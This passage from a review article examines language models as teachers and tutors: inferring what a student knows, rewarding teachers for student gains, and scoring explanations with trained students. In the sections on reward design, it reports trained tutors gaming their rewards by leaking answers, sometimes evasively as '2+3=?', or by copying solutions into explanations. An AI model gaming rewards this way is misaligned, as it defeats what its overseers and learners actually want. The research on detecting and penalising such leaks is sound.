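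An invented graph shows how these rules can give different results. From the start S, a student can go to A or B. From A it can go to C or D, and from B only to E. The rewards are 1 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C, 5 for D and 4 for E. The student goes from S to A to C and earns 2 points. It evidently does not know A→D, which would have brought its total to 6. It cannot know both S→B and B→E, because that path would have earned it 7, but it may know only S→B, only B→E, or neither. If these three possibilities are equally likely, the connections score as follows.

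| Connection | Reward heuristic | Best points from there on | Average path total | Bayes-optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S→A | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| S→B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1.67 |
| A→C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A→D | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B→E | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1.67 |

Revealing A→D is certain to gain the student 4 points. Revealing B→E has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 points and otherwise gains nothing, because it helps only if the student already knows how to reach B. The reward heuristic picks B→E anyway, and both puzzle models also favour the route through B.

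Harootonian and colleagues also tested two weakened Bayesian teachers. One accepts any state of knowledge that makes the observed path possible, even one that would have given the student a better path. In the invented graph, it would still prefer A→D, by 1.5 to 0.75. The other ignores the path, so it might reveal S→A, which the student has just used.

A real teacher is not perfectly consistent, so each model turns its values into probabilities:

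P(x) = exp(β · U(x)) / sum over all connections x′ of exp(β · U(x′)).

A teacher with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always chooses the connection with the highest value. With β set to 1 in the invented graph, the Bayes-optimal teacher would choose A→D 81% of the time and the reward heuristic would choose it 26% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence of which strategy a teacher is using, but choices over many graphs give stronger evidence. On graphs where the strategies favor the same connection, a choice doesn't show which one the teacher is using. In the example that opens the study's instructions, for instance, the best connection to reveal also has the largest reward sum.

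### Which models looked like mentalisers

The study tested 12 language models, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. Each model played about 30 to 40 separate teachers, and each teacher advised students on 20 graphs and their mirror images without being told how its advice turned out. The Bayes-optimal teacher best explained most models' choices. People were more divided, with some mentalising and others apparently using heuristics.

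The exceptions were o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose simulated teachers were split between strategies much as people were. Since o3-mini ran at a high reasoning setting, more reasoning does not seem to guarantee that a model will work out what a student knows.

Most models also scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher. The score divides the value of the chosen connection by the value of the best one, so B→E in the invented graph would score 0.42. High scores are not independent evidence of mentalising, because they are calculated from the Bayes-optimal values. Comparing the models' scores on individual graphs with people's scores is more informative. The two correlated strongly for seven models (0.76 to 0.89), so graphs that were hard for people tended to be hard for those models too. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

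### Listing what the student may not know

A second experiment added a preparatory step to training. In each of 15 rounds, some teachers first named three connections that the student probably didn't know, others first named three connections to the largest rewards, and a third group gave advice straight away. The rounds reused five graphs and their mirror images. All the teachers then advised students on five test graphs without the extra step. On these graphs, following the reward heuristic led to poor advice.

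In the earlier study, people who had practised listing what the student might not know taught better, even after the listing step was removed. The language models made sensible lists but did not reliably teach better. Several did worse on the test graphs, most noticeably after practising with large rewards, and some already did worse during training. The Bayes-optimal teacher still described the models' choices better than the reward heuristic did.

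Models that already taught nearly perfectly had little room to improve, which may explain the lack of benefit but not the harm. The prompts may have contributed. As printed, both versions include a worked example in which the student moves from node 4 to node 6, but the graph in that example has no connection from 4 to 6. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models treated the added step as one more instruction and did not use its result when choosing what to teach.

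### What a good fit leaves open

A good fit shows that a model's choices depended on the student's path in roughly the way correct inference would require, but not that the model represented the student's knowledge. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a complicated rule that maps paths and rewards directly to good advice. A harder test would use graphs designed to make such rules fail, or students that plan in unfamiliar ways.

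The task also made it much easier for the teacher to work out what the student knew. The prompt listed every connection and reward, and it included an instruction to assume that the student had taken the best path it knew. Real students make careless mistakes, and a teacher often has to ask questions before it has any evidence of what they know.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested how well a model persuades when it must ask what its listener knows and values. The persuader had to get a simple program to choose one of three policy proposals by telling it some facts about them and withholding others. When the prompt stated what the program knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When the persuader had to ask, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, and people 29%. In that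 condition, o3 revealed more facts than people did (5.3 per game against 2.5) and asked fewer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), the same researchers had found this weakness in OpenAI's earlier o1-preview.

Persuading someone by withholding facts differs from teaching, and the program never volunteered any information. When people took the program's place, o3 succeeded 51% of the time even when it had to find out what they knew and valued. But the contrast between 65% and 6% shows how much a model's apparent ability to reason about other minds can depend on a prompt that supplies the relevant facts.

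### Inferring a misconception from answers

In *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024), the teacher was not told which of several misconceptions a student held. It had to work this out while choosing examples to correct the misconception. One student might multiply fractions by the method for adding them, and answer that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5. Another might add by the method for multiplying, and answer that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6. The first student needs examples of multiplication, and the second needs examples of addition. In each round the teacher posed a problem, saw the student's answer and then revealed the correct one, but it could not explain anything in words.

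The three tasks were fractions, the past tense of English verbs, and a mystery function that computes a·x + b for some numbers and is undefined for others. In the function task, students were wrong either about b or about when the function is undefined. The simulated students were probabilistic programs that updated their beliefs after every example.

Ross and Andreas built a teacher called ATOM that models the student explicitly. After each answer, it picks the student type α that makes all the answers so far most probable:

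choose α to maximise the sum over i of log P(answer i | earlier examples, problem i, α).

ATOM then chooses the example that would most raise this type of student's belief in the correct rule. It was compared with GPT-4, which was prompted with a description of the possible student types and an instruction to infer which one it was teaching.

With simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a teacher that was given the student's type from the start. GPT-4 did better than randomly chosen examples, but worse than both ATOM and a program that guessed a type at the outset and never revised that guess. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the type when asked at the end of a session.

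| Task | Possible types | GPT-4's accuracy (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| Fractions | 2 | 66.67 | 50 |
| Functions | 2 | 53.47 | 50 |

The fractions figure comes from only six sessions. On functions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.2% after 10 examples to 53.47% after 40. Ross and Andreas attribute the drop to the model giving too much weight to recent answers. After 40 examples, many students had learned the rule, so their latest answers no longer showed what they had first believed.

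GPT-4's choice of examples supports the same interpretation. In the function task, GPT-4 chose different examples for the two types of student when the prompt named the student's type, but gave both types much the same examples when it had to infer the type.

Ross and Andreas then had the teachers work with people on the function task, using hints to give them the false beliefs. ATOM identified the student's type 71.33% of the time and GPT-4 52.61%, barely better than guessing. Yet people learned about equally well from both, and significantly better than from random examples. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which may make a function easier for people to work out. Telling GPT-4 the type that ATOM had inferred did not improve its teaching further. A language model can therefore teach well while knowing very little about the student, by choosing examples that suit almost anyone.

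### Removing or falsifying what the teacher knows

Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether language models changed their advice when information about the student was deleted from the prompt. They took 75 situations from a program that teaches children to solve equations and removed one item at a time from each, such as the student's mistakes or the skills involved. Of GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed its advice significantly, and only when the prompt left out the mistakes. One significant result in 15 tests is about what chance would produce. But the test could have missed modest adjustments, because it compared each change with the difference between randomly paired pieces of advice, most of which came from different situations.

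*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared tutors that were told a student's actual misconception with tutors that were told a deliberately wrong one. GPT-5-mini played students with misconceptions in mathematics, and the tutors were five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Students did about equally well on a later problem in both cases. Either the tutors made little use of the diagnosis, or GPT-5-mini was so easy to correct that any clear explanation worked. The tutors were also poor at diagnosing misconceptions themselves. The best of them picked the right misconception from a list of 55 in 54.5% of cases.

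The clearest benefit from modelling a student comes from a stronger teacher that could run experiments. In *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an agent that could take only a limited number of actions per task. The teacher recorded where the student failed, proposed reasons and tested them, for example by giving the student longer and longer inventories to restock. It kept an instruction only if the student then did better on practice tasks. The student completed 75.00% of new tasks without teaching, 81.04% with instructions from a teacher that saw failures but built no model of the student, and 86.46% with the full method.

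The full method scored highest in all four runs, by 0.8 to 10 points. It helped most on tasks where the student tended to run out of actions, and not at all on arithmetic. With a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, the ordinary teacher recommended checking the stock of each item separately, and the student completed none of the inventory tasks. When the teacher that had studied the student told it to fetch all the stock levels in one query, the student completed 92% of them.

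When Liu and Wu removed the proposed reasons for failure from the method, the teacher became much worse at predicting which tasks the student would complete. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes, rose from 0.041 to 0.180, where always predicting 50% would give 0.25. The student's success rate fell from 87.5% to 83.3%. Removing the tests instead lowered it by the same amount, so some of the full method's advantage may come from having more evidence about the student. Each drop amounts to about five of 120 attempts in a single run. When the teacher worked from a deliberately false profile of the student, none of its 48 proposed instructions helped enough to be kept.

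A weaker teacher may fail to adapt even when the student tells it what is wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, students rejected unsuitable help and said why. They averaged 48.6% with an untrained Qwen3-8B as their teacher and 69.0% after it had trained on students with varied needs.

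## Training the teacher on the student's improvement

Most of the teachers described so far were trained to solve problems rather than explain them. The Japanese company Sakana AI calls the usual training of reasoning models "learning to solve" and argues that it prepares them poorly for teaching smaller models. A reasoning trace that skips a hard step gets the same reward as one that explains it, as long as both reach the right answer.

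An alternative is to reward the teacher for the student's result. The teacher writes several explanations of the same question, a student model reads each one, and the student's performance gives each explanation a score. Training then makes the teacher more likely to write explanations like those that scored above average. If explanation i has score Rᵢ, the size of the adjustment depends on

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average score for this question) / (standard deviation of those scores).

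The student's unaided performance on a question doesn't depend on the explanation. Subtracting it from every score would leave Aᵢ unchanged, so under this rule rewarding the student's final success has the same effect as rewarding task gain.

When a teacher model is rewarded for its student's improvement, the easiest way to raise the student's score is often to give it the answer. Much of the work on these rewards has aimed to prevent this.

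### Explaining a solution the teacher already has

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave the teacher both the question and its solution, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. A model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds, so weak models make little progress on hard problems. Giving the teacher the solution avoids this problem, because the teacher can learn from its first explanation.

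They call these models Reinforcement-Learned Teachers. Write x for the question, a for the solution and r for the teacher's explanation. The reward is

reward = solution term − λ · divergence term.

The solution term measures how probable the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

average of log student(a | x, r) + α · minimum of log student(a | x, r).

The divergence term measures how surprising the explanation itself is to a student that has seen only the question:

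average of KL( teacher(r | x, a) ‖ student(r | x) ) + α · maximum of the same quantity.

The averages, minimum and maximum run over individual tokens. The minimum and maximum make it harder for a teacher to hide one confusing step in a long, otherwise easy explanation. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

The problem about Natalia's clips, with invented probabilities, shows why the reward needs both terms. In one explanation, the teacher works out that she sold 24 clips in May and adds them to April's 48. Another consists only of "The answer is 72." Suppose the student gives the solution a probability of 0.90 after the first and 0.99 after the second. Leaving out the minimum, the solution term is then −0.11 for the worked explanation and −0.01 for the bare answer, so the bare answer scores higher on this term alone.

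The divergence term reverses this ranking. The teacher has seen the solution and is almost certain to write "72", but a student that has seen only the question might give that token a probability of 5%. The divergence at that token is then about 3, which averages to 0.75 over the answer's four tokens because the other three are easy to predict. With the divergence weighted by 3, a worked explanation whose divergence averages 0.1 gets a total reward of −0.11 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.41, while the bare answer gets −0.01 − 3 × 0.75 = −2.26.

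When Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the divergence term, it learned to copy the solution into its explanation, confirming that the shortcut is real. Students fine-tuned on its output averaged 34.1% on three tests, below the 39.2% they had scored before fine-tuning. Students of a teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%. Removing only the minimum and maximum from the reward lowered the average to 47.4% and made the explanations much longer, with repetitive steps.

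The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with a second model of that size as its student. The teacher then explained about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. The table compares new students trained on these explanations with students trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Another model had cleaned up the DeepSeek-R1 traces, while Cetin and colleagues left their teacher's text unedited. Scores are averages (%) over a set of 500 MATH problems, AIME 2024, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

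| Student | Training examples | Untrained | DeepSeek-R1 traces | Trained teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The leads of 2.9 and 1.8 points with the full dataset are small. Each student answered each question only once, and one extra correct AIME answer accounts for 1.1 points of either lead. The leads of 5 to 6 points with 1,000 examples are more convincing. A teacher with 7 billion parameters also helped a student with 32 billion that was much better at solving the problems, so a teacher that already has the solution evidently doesn't need to be the stronger model.

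The small teacher still relied on the large one, because it trained briefly on the DeepSeek-R1 traces to learn the format before the reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per question at that stage, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The student trained on the top-ranked set achieved 90% of the improvement that the DeepSeek-R1 traces had brought. Much of the method's success may therefore come from supplying the solutions and selecting a good explanation, with the reinforcement learning adding the rest.

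The student's weights never change while the teacher trains, so the reward measures how the student reads an explanation, not what it learns from one. This leaves open whether explanations with a higher reward also teach the student more. In the ranking experiment they did, as the students' final scores correlated strongly with the reward rank of their training text (above 0.89).

In another test, the students went on from the first round of teaching to reinforcement learning on correct answers, the same order that Mistral had followed. After this second stage, a student that had started from the trained teacher's explanations scored 50.5%, one that had started from DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 48.3%, and one that had started from the unedited traces of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve problems scored 38.6%. The first and last of these students provide the most direct comparison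 between learning to teach and learning to solve, but the comparison is unequal because the solver did not have the solutions in its prompt and apparently had no warm-up on DeepSeek-R1 traces.

The other test used countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher explained 16,000 of these puzzles without further training. A model that had practised the puzzles with a reward for correct answers scored 50.8%, and a student that learned from the teacher's explanations did better. Explaining a known solution may therefore transfer to new subjects more easily than finding one. But the method needs solutions, and Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that where none exist, a small teacher might again depend on a larger model.

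*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) describes a different response to the same mismatch. The teacher practises continuing from a student's partial reasoning and earns a reward when the continuation ends in a correct answer. This accustoms the teacher to the kinds of partial reasoning students produce, but the reward still measures whether the teacher succeeds rather than whether the student improves.

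### Tutoring without giving away the solution

A tutor that talks with a student gives it explanations directly rather than through a training set, and has more ways to give away the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained such a tutor with a method called PedagogicalRL. The tutor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the student, Llama-3.1-8B, discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. The student then answered the same problem several times with the conversation still in its prompt.

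The reward was

share of correct answers − λ · (1 if any judge objects, 0 if none does).

The judges were prompted language models that checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was constructive. Suppose good hints would raise a student's success rate to 60%, and telling it the answer would raise it to 100%. If the judges catch the tutor telling, its reward is 1 − λ, which is still higher than the 0.6 for hints whenever λ is below 0.4. The table shows results from real conversations, with a different model counting the leaks.

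| Tutor | Rise in student's accuracy (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

When the tutor was rewarded only for the student's success, it learned to give away the answer. Tutors with little or no penalty for leaking the answer also found ways around an instruction not to reveal it, such as asking the student "2+3=?" when the solution was 5. A penalty of 1.5 cut leaks to 5.4% but reduced the student's improvement by 15 points. The trend is uneven, since a penalty of 1.25 led to fewer leaks and more improvement than a penalty of 1.0, so small differences between these runs mean little.

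The reward still had to include the student's success. A tutor rewarded only for satisfying the judges rarely leaked, but its students improved by only 7.6 points. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial model built for tutoring, leaked in 0.9% of conversations, and its students improved even less, by 4.3 points.

### Students that refuse unsuitable help

Xu and colleagues wanted the teacher to adapt to different students without a list of rules for good teaching, so their system, Sherpa, rewards the teacher only for the student's improvement. Qwen3-8B taught the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B, using MATH problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not.

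An episode has three stages:

1. In preparation, the teacher solves the problem privately and keeps its draft. During training, the system skips a problem if three attempts fail.
2. In tutoring, the teacher sends up to ten messages. It can write private reasoning before each one and can stop early.
3. In testing, the student tries to solve the problem eight times with the accepted part of the conversation in its prompt. The reward is its task gain, measured against eight attempts without the conversation.

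Every message must pass two checks before it reaches the student. The *guidance gate* blocks any message that contains the final answer, including arithmetic that evaluates to it, but allows partial solutions. For Natalia's clips, it should block "48 + 24" as well as "72", so the teacher can't give away an answer by asking a question like "2+3=?". The *adaptive gate* then checks whether the message suits this type of student. If either gate blocks a message, the teacher receives a scripted complaint instead of a reply from the student model.

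Xu and colleagues used four types of student in training and held back three others to test whether the teacher could adapt to new types.

| Student type | What it accepts | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any guidance that does not reveal the answer | Yes |
| Attempt | An explanation of what is right, wrong or missing in its latest attempt | Yes |
| Subgoal | The current subgoal and how it helps to solve the whole problem | Yes |
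| Contrast | Two options for the same step and the key difference between them | Yes |
| Causal | The reason why a particular step is valid | No |
| Step | Exactly one new step, worked out and briefly explained | No |
| Verification | A check of an earlier result by another method | No |

All seven use the same underlying model, which solved 36% of the test problems unaided. The next table gives its accuracy (%) after tutoring.

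| Teacher | Student type "None" | Four training types | Three new types | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| PedagogicalRL | 63.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| Sherpa, trained on "None" only | 63.1 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Sherpa, trained on "Subgoal" only | 78.7 | 74.5 | 59.9 | 68.2 |
| Sherpa, trained on four types | 76.2 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, untrained | 78.1 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 70.1 |

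Training with undemanding students raised the overall score by only 3.4 points, to 52.0%. Training with four types of student raised it to 69.0%, close to the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a far stronger general model. Three training runs averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

Training with demanding students seems to have improved the teacher's explanations for any student, beyond helping it get past the gates. The "None" student, which has no adaptive gate, scored 76.2% with the teacher trained on four student types and 63.1% with the teacher trained only on "None" students. After a single accepted message, students gained 25 points with the four-type teacher and 4 with the untrained one.

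That makes it less clear how much of the gain comes from adapting. A teacher trained only on "Subgoal" students reached 68.2%, which is within the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that explaining subgoals especially helps this student model. The evidence for diversity comes mainly from the new types, where the four-type teacher led by 5 points. Most of that lead came from the "Step" student, which the "Subgoal" teacher rarely satisfied.

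The four-type teacher also helped student models it had not trained with. Averaged over the seven types, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 37.5% with the untrained teacher to 53.5% with the four-type teacher, and Gemma-3-1B's rose from 14.3% to 21.7%. The PedagogicalRL teacher produced little or no improvement in either student.

Two evaluations did not use simulated students. In the first, the teaching part of MathTutorBench, a trained scoring model compares a tutor's reply with a human teacher's reply in the same conversation. It rated the untrained model's reply above the human teacher's 52.5% of the time, PedagogicalRL's 63.2%, Gemini's 72.4% and Sherpa's 79.2%. The benchmark seems to measure something different from student improvement. The teacher trained on undemanding students scored 73.4% although its students had done only slightly better than the untrained teacher's, and the "Subgoal"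 teacher scored 67.0% although its students had done far better. The second evaluation tested whether a model could locate a student's first mistake. Training lowered Sherpa's score on it from 37.1% to 30.3%, while Gemini scored 80.3%.

Xu and colleagues also recruited 96 high school teachers to compare replies from the trained and untrained models. The replies were written for 320 contexts, drawn from 80 conversations in which a student had not yet given an accepted answer. The teachers preferred the trained model 728 times and the untrained one 187 times, with 45 ties, so they chose the trained model in 79.6% of the judgments that were not ties. They favoured it both for requests like those in its training and for requests absent from its training, although a minority found its explanations overwhelming. Gemini had added a sentence to every context stating what kind of help the student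 wanted. The study therefore compared how well the models answered clear requests, and did not measure whether students learned from the replies.

Xu and colleagues argue that their results favour rewarding outcomes over predefined teaching criteria. When they added a penalty of 0.5 for each kind of gate failure, student accuracy fell to 57.5% and the MathTutorBench score to 66.0%. A penalty of 0.25, however, left student accuracy at 69.1% and reduced only the benchmark score. Moreover, the gates are themselves predefined criteria, since they determine which messages can help the student at all. Xu and colleagues respond that these criteria belong to the learner and that other students could have different ones.

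### Testing on a new problem

Sherpa and PedagogicalRL both test the student on the problem it has just discussed, with the teacher's words still in its prompt. Sherpa's guidance gate lets the teacher do everything except the last step, so a student can score well by following a nearly complete solution. Xu and colleagues argue that the gate allows substantial help but still leaves the student to work out the final answer. They do not report results on related problems that the teacher had not discussed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues list the lack of a later transfer test as a limitation of their work.

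Two of the PedagogicalRL researchers have since worked on this problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tested the student on a variant of the tutored problem, with different numbers or a different story. They also replaced everything the tutor had said with "(hidden)", so that only the student's own words remained. If the student solved a share p₀ of its attempts at the variant beforehand and p₁ afterwards, an improvement counted as

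(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

The tutors, called Eduardo, were rewarded according to how much of the gap to a perfect score the student closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% counted as 0.5. A conversation earned this reward only if a judge model found that the tutor had said nothing false and had not given the student the solution.

Students improved less on the new problems. Those taught by the 27-billion-parameter Eduardo improved by 0.46 on the problem they had discussed and by 0.29 on the variant. Students of the untrained version improved by 0.44 and 0.22. A test on the tutored problem can therefore show a much larger gain than the student can carry over to other problems. This probably applies to Sherpa's scores too.

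Macina and colleagues found that testing the student on a new problem and hiding the tutor's messages during the test were not enough to stop the tutor from giving away solutions, even though it would seem to gain nothing by doing so. The table compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter Eduardo. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's.

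| Training | Improvement on new problems | Solution handed over (%) | Preferred to human teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| Without the checks for errors and handovers | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Tested on the tutored problem instead | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |

A student can copy the tutor's solution into its own messages, and the copy remains when the tutor's words are removed. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it either, so the tutor kept doing it unless the checks penalized it. The three tutors behaved very differently but produced almost the same improvement. All the competent tutors in the study produced improvements between 0.19 and 0.29, and even two that gave away the solution in most conversations reached 0.13 to 0.14. Macina and colleagues conclude that simulated gain is a useful training signal but a poor way to rank tutors.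 Their comparison of training methods used a single run and one model size.

Leak rates are hard to compare between studies as well. Their judge found handovers in 93% of conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 83% of those with a published PedagogicalRL tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found leaks in only 29% of conversations with the same untrained model. The difference is probably partly because the newer judge also counts it as a handover when a tutor makes the remaining work trivial, which Sherpa's guidance gate would often permit.

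A reward based on one problem also discourages habits that help later. The large Eduardo stopped assigning independent work entirely, because practice on further problems could not help before the test. It did ask students to justify their reasoning more often, in 22% of its moves, up from 9%, although the reward did not explicitly encourage this.

### What the simulated students leave out

In Sherpa, the teacher relies on hints in the student's refusals to adapt its teaching. When a message fails the "Contrast" student's gate, the student may reply with a scripted request to see two plausible choices and the difference that makes one of them work. The teacher has to follow this request, but it does not have to work out a hidden need from the student's mistakes. This is much easier than inferring a misconception, which GPT-4 did poorly in Ross and Andreas's experiments. Xu and colleagues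 made the replies informative on purpose, so that the teacher could discover each student's preference. They accept that real students may not know what they need and leave that case to future work. They used neutral complaints such as "I am still confused by that response" in a separate analysis of the student designs, but the teacher there followed fixed strategies, so the analysis did not test whether a trained teacher could manage without the hints.

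The preferences are also artificial because the gates create differences that the student models do not have, by withholding explanations that might have helped. When Xu and colleagues removed the gates, three student models from different families responded in much the same way to the six teaching strategies. Models that they prompted to have preferences often generated complaints about an unsuitable message but continued solving the problem.

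Human students differ, and simulations of them are not yet realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews the evidence, including complaints from instructors that simulated students are too attentive and too articulate. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models predict what real students said next in online mathematics tutoring. When the real student made a mistake, models prompted to act as students made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time. One of these prompts was adapted from PedagogicalRL. Small models fine-tuned on real conversations made the same mistake 5% to 8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so only 19% of the time even when given a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation.

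The teams behind both newer projects reply that they avoid this kind of acting. Macina and colleagues give their student no role to play, so its errors are real failures of the model. Xu and colleagues say they wanted students with distinct needs that could still benefit from guidance, and did not try to imitate human mistakes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* supports judging a simulator by its purpose, but adds that a simulator that suits one use may not suit another. A weak model that makes genuine errors is a reasonable student for training a teacher of weak models, but it gives the teacher little practice with the errors that children make.

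None of the three tutoring projects measured whether people learned more from its tutor. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend controlled trials with real students before anyone deploys such a tutor widely.

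## Scoring explanations by a student trained to imitate the teacher

The tutors in the previous section earned rewards when their students reached the correct answer. This reward can favour explanations that have little to do with how the tutor reaches its own answers. Simulation gain instead measures how much explanations help a student predict the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

Pruthi and colleagues worked out how to measure this with trained students in a paper posted in 2020 and published in 2022. In their admissions example, an applicant learns to predict a committee's decisions from past ones. A remark such as "We received far too many applications" would not help the applicant, because it applies equally to everyone the committee rejected.

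Two student models start out identical. One trains on the teacher's labels alone, and the other trains on the same labels plus the teacher's explanations. Both then label new inputs without seeing explanations. A student's agreement with the teacher, P[S(x) = T(x)], is the share of test inputs on which their labels match. The simulation gain is the agreement of the student trained with explanations minus the agreement of the student trained without them.

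The teacher's labels serve as both the training targets and the answer key, so gold labels aren't used. If the teacher calls an enthusiastic film review negative, the student must also call it negative to be scored as correct. In the main experiment, the teacher classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly, so a student that judged every review correctly would agree with the teacher only about 93.5% of the time. The best student agreed with the teacher on 96.6% of reviews, so it must have repeated the teacher's mistake on at least about 3% of them.

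### Learning from highlighted words

The explanations in these experiments were highlighted words. The teacher was BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018 that classifies text but could not write explanations. Researchers had proposed many methods for finding the words that matter most to such a model, but their results differed. Pruthi and colleagues used each of seven methods to pick the most important tenth of the words in film reviews. All but one pair of methods shared at most 30% of their choices, compared with the 10% expected from random choices. A score based on students offered a way to choose between the methods.

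A student has to be able to use the highlights during training and do without them afterwards. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of arranging this. The first, *attention regularisation*, works on the student's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes as the model processes the text. It adds a penalty when these weights fall on different words from the teacher's highlights:

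loss = −log P(T(x) | x) + λ · KL(α_expl ‖ α_student).

Here α_student is the student's attention distribution over the words, and α_expl is uniform over the highlighted words and almost zero elsewhere. The student therefore learns which words to attend to as well as what to answer.

The second way, *multi-task learning*, has the student predict which words the teacher highlighted, in addition to the teacher's label:

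loss = −log P(T(x) | x) − log P(e | x),

where e is the set of highlighted words. Hsieh and colleagues later used the same structure for written rationales. Both tasks share most of the student's weights, so learning to find the important words can improve the weights that produce the label.

Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods on explanations from people, who had labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported their judgement. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised a BERT-base student's agreement with the human labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank to 2.9 points. Multi-task learning did not help at 600 reviews and added 1.4 points at 1,200. The student did worse as the researchers randomly deleted more highlights (a correlation of −0.72), so the score responds to at least this crude kind of damage. Because the teachers had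 also supplied the labels, predicting the teacher's answer was the same task as predicting the correct one.

### What the students learned from a model

The main experiment used BERT-base as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of reviews on which students agreed with it. LIME repeatedly changes the input and fits a simple model to the effects. "Attention" means the words the teacher attended to most. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

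| Highlighted words | BERT-base, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multi-task, 4,000 | BiLSTM, multi-task, 4,000 | BiLSTM, multi-task, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

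Attention-based highlights raised the BERT-base student's agreement from 91.5% to 93.9% with 1,000 reviews. They also did best with multi-task learning and helped the BiLSTM, which has no attention weights to regularise, so their success is probably not only due to attention regularisation suiting them. LIME, one of the most popular methods, made almost no difference to the BERT-base student.

In question answering, the teacher was SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, and its explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in a passage. For a question about who voices Mabel in *Gravity Falls*, an explanation would link "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". After training on 250 examples, a student that learned to direct its attention along these links scored 7.9 F1 points higher than one trained without explanations. F1 gives credit for answers that partly match the teacher's. The gain fell to 2.9 points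 with 4,000 examples and disappeared with 16,000. The explanations let the student learn from fewer examples, much as PaLM's rationales did for Hsieh and colleagues, but it could learn the same things from enough of the teacher's answers alone.

### Why the test withholds the explanations

Suppose the admissions committee attached a note to every file, writing "see page 1" if it admitted the applicant and "see page 2" if it rejected them. Someone who received the note with a new file could predict the decision every time without knowing anything about the committee's standards. The notes would not help someone who had seen them only on old files, because that person would still have to predict the decision to know which note a new file would get.

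The "trivial" explanations in the table work like these notes. They highlight the first tenth of the words if the teacher classified the review as positive and the next tenth if negative. A predictor given these highlights at test time can get a perfect score, and methods that show the explanation to a simulator share this weakness. Without the highlights at test time, the BERT-base student's agreement fell to 82.8%, almost 9 points lower than with no explanations at all. Attention regularisation had presumably taught it to focus on the opening of each review, regardless of where the reviewer's opinion appeared.

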